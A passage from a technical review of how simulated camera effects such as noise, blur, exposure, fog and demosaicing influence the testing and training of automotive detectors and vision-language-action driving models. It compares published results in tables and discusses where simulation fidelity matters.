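The two studies seem to disagree about demosaicing because they tested different things. Elmquist and colleagues compared two finished colour images, one of which had gone through a colour mosaic and demosaicing, while Liu and colleagues compared finished colour images with raw mosaics. Liu and colleagues also found that demosaicing made little difference at ten bits or more.

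The exposure results are compatible for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues shortened the simulated exposure before adding sensor noise and rounding the values, while Elmquist and colleagues slightly darkened finished images. Both studies also found that large changes in colour or tone can prevent a detector from working well on images unlike its training data.

Light level explains much of the remaining difference. In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 cameras with different apertures and pixel sizes. They placed one car 25 to 200 metres away on a country road and ran a YOLOv5 detector pretrained on COCO.

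Changing from day to night affected detection far more than changing the camera. In daylight, raising the camera's MTF50 from 75 to 125 cycles per millimetre let the detector find cars about 20 metres further away with the same accuracy. At night, the same improvement in sharpness helped less. Cameras with equal MTF50 sometimes gave clearly different detection results, so a simulation that matches only this value may still give the wrong detection results.

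In a separate test with one camera, more light stopped improving detection above about 10 lux. The threshold would be different for another camera, but this result helps explain why noise hardly mattered in a well-lit laboratory. A tester could repeat Elmquist and colleagues' experiment at several light levels to find where noise begins to matter for their own detector.

### Camera effects in training data

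In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) randomly varied chromatic aberration, blur, exposure, noise and colour in simulated training images. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on the original images plus one altered copy of each, then tested it on real images from KITTI. The table gives AP for cars, starting from 2,975 training images.

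| Effects in the altered copies | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Trained on GTA | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 0.546 | 0.468 | 0.627 |
| Chromatic aberration | 0.611 | 0.489 | 0.633 |
| Blur | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.621 |
| Exposure | 0.574 | 0.480 | 0.623 |
| Noise | 0.586 | 0.481 | 0.628 |
| Colour | 0.586 | 0.486 | 0.641 |
| All five | 0.619 | 0.512 | 0.649 |

Every effect helped with simulated images. The gains were smaller with Cityscapes, whose photographs already contain real camera effects. Blur and exposure slightly lowered the score there. Colour helped Cityscapes most, probably because its images have a different colour cast from KITTI's.

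Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the altered copies doubled the number of images while the number of passes through the data stayed the same. A comparison with plain Gaussian noise partly addresses this. On the full set of about 21,000 images, plain noise lowered AP by 0.013 for Virtual KITTI and raised it by 0.022 for GTA, while all five effects together raised AP by 0.043 for Virtual KITTI and 0.061 for GTA.

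The benefit depended on the datasets. In *Sensor Transfer*, Carlson and colleagues applied the same hand-picked ranges to another set of GTA images, half of them taken at night. AP rose from 0.301 to 0.349 on Cityscapes but fell from 0.510 to 0.489 on KITTI. When a network set the strengths to match each real dataset, AP reached 0.355 on Cityscapes and 0.527 on KITTI. Three generative networks that made the images look more real did worse on KITTI, changing AP by between −0.055 and +0.002. EPE-GAN's good results therefore don't extend to every generative method.

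*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) presents a simulated street dataset that includes a sensor model. The model applies Gaussian noise, automatic exposure, gamma, chromatic aberration and blur to linear, high-dynamic-range renderings, with settings that approximate the Cityscapes camera. The paper reports that the model narrows the gap between simulated and real images.

In a comparison of segmentation networks trained on four simulated datasets, the one trained on VALERIE22 gave the best results on three of five real datasets: Cityscapes, BDD100K and a collection from India. This comparison can't show how much the sensor model contributed, because the simulated datasets also differ in their buildings, people and rendering software.

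### Better training data and better tests

A simulator that produces good training images may still predict detector failures poorly. In a training study, researchers measure how well the detector works on real images, but not whether it fails on a simulated image when it fails on the matching real one.

Suppose a program simulates three times as much motion blur as the real camera produces. Training on its images could make a detector more tolerant of blur and raise its score on real photographs. But a tester who used the same program to find a safe speed would predict failures at a third of the actual failure speed.

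Varied image effects can also help training even when they are inaccurate. Carlson and colleagues' colour-channel shifts model chromatic aberration poorly, but they gave the largest gain of any single effect with Virtual KITTI. The shifts may have stopped the detector from relying on the perfectly aligned edges in rendered images.

Variety doesn't always help, as tests of digital alterations with ImageNet-ES showed. The most direct evidence is that Elmquist and colleagues' colour matching improved a simulation for testing but made it worse for training. A developer who wants to use one simulator for both needs to validate it separately for each.

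### Synthetic corruptions and real bad conditions

A third purpose is to rank models. Agnihotri and colleagues compared segmentation models' scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on real street images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, and found a correlation of 0.759. A linear fit to the synthetic scores would therefore explain 58% of the variation in the real scores (0.759 squared). For the brightness filter and real night scenes, the correlation is 0.270, so a linear fit would explain only 7%.

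The weak result for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness filter makes images brighter. Even a darkening filter would leave out the noise, long exposures and headlight glare of real night images. The study used only severity level 3, so it can't show whether another level would match real conditions better.

Each model's worst score on any synthetic corruption predicted its real score slightly better than its average score did. This may help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't identify the images on which the chosen model will fail. Fog, rain and snow change the scene, and night affects both the scene and the camera, so the study provides no direct evidence about simulated lens blur, faulty white balance or damaged pixels.

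### Newer driving models

Most of the detectors above are small by current standards, and many newer driving systems don't output boxes. An end-to-end system turns sensor data directly into a planned path. A vision-language-action model also outputs a text explanation of its plan.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. The model predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. They altered the images from all cameras and measured the average distance between the predicted points and the car's actual path. The noise strengths are standard deviations in grey levels out of 255.

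| Change to the images | Average error (m) | Explanation changed | Path difference above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Noise, 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
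| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The average error hardly changed, even with very strong noise. Predicting that the car would continue straight ahead at constant speed gave an error of 6.32 metres, and the model kept 93% of its advantage over that prediction at the highest noise level. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which image noise doesn't affect. Errors grew most in scenes with a vehicle ahead (by up to 0.34 metres) or a stop signal (by up to 0.36 metres).

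The values in the last column are much larger than the typical distance between the original and altered paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj square the distances between the two paths at all 64 points, add them up and take the square root. A result of 5 metres therefore corresponds to a typical difference of 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres, at each point. That is far less than the several lanes they say a 5-metre difference is enough to cross at highway speed, though it could still matter beside a cyclist or a kerb.

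It is unclear how many of these differences the image changes caused, because the model's output is partly random. The team reset the random seed before each run, so identical images would give identical results, but a tiny change in the image can still alter one word and then everything that follows. Running the model on clean images with several different seeds would show how much its explanations and paths vary by chance.

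When the explanation changed, the path differed 5.3 times as much on average as when it stayed the same. A monitor could use such changes to detect trouble, but a car on the road has no clean image to compare with. The model described a clear lane just as confidently when the image was badly degraded, so the wording itself did not indicate a problem.

The simulated defects have the same weaknesses as older filters. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe noise of 10 grey levels as typical of a camera sensor. In the earlier sensor example, without denoising, a mid-grey pixel would have that much noise if it collected only about 36 electrons, as on a road under street lamps. The brightness changes multiply finished pixel values and add no noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the noise lacks the patterns of real hardware and that the predicted path never affects the next image.

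Other recent studies extend the tests to different tasks and defects:

- *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests path prediction by vision-language models with six sensor corruptions and five kinds of altered text instructions.
- *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how camera defects affect the accuracy of models' answers to driving questions and how well their confidence matches that accuracy. It covers models with up to 10 billion parameters, including a newer version of Alpamayo.
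- *PriorEye* (2026) places overlays captured with a real camera, including fingerprints and handprints, on the images of an end-to-end planner. The planner lost less performance when it could also use stored images of the area. The handprints are added to the pixel values, so they can brighten the image but not block light.

Two studies let the system's decisions affect what it sees next. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) corrupts the camera, the laser scanner or both for a whole route in the CARLA simulator, so it represents a dirty lens better than a sudden fault. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies defects to recorded data, to the driving computer on a test bench and to a real vehicle while it drives. The vehicle test uses real scenes instead of rendered ones, but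 the added defects are still simulated.

These studies vary the kind or strength of a defect. To learn how much camera-model fidelity matters, a tester would have to run the same driving model on a simple simulation of one defect, a careful simulation of it, and real images with the defect, then compare the results. The test must also account for image size. Alpamayo R1 works with images of roughly 180,000 pixels, so its software must first shrink a two-megapixel camera image to about an eleventh of its pixels. Averaging 11 pixels cuts independent noise to 30% of its strength, but the correlated noise left by demosaicing falls less. The tester should therefore add noise to the full-size raw image and let the model's own software shrink the result.
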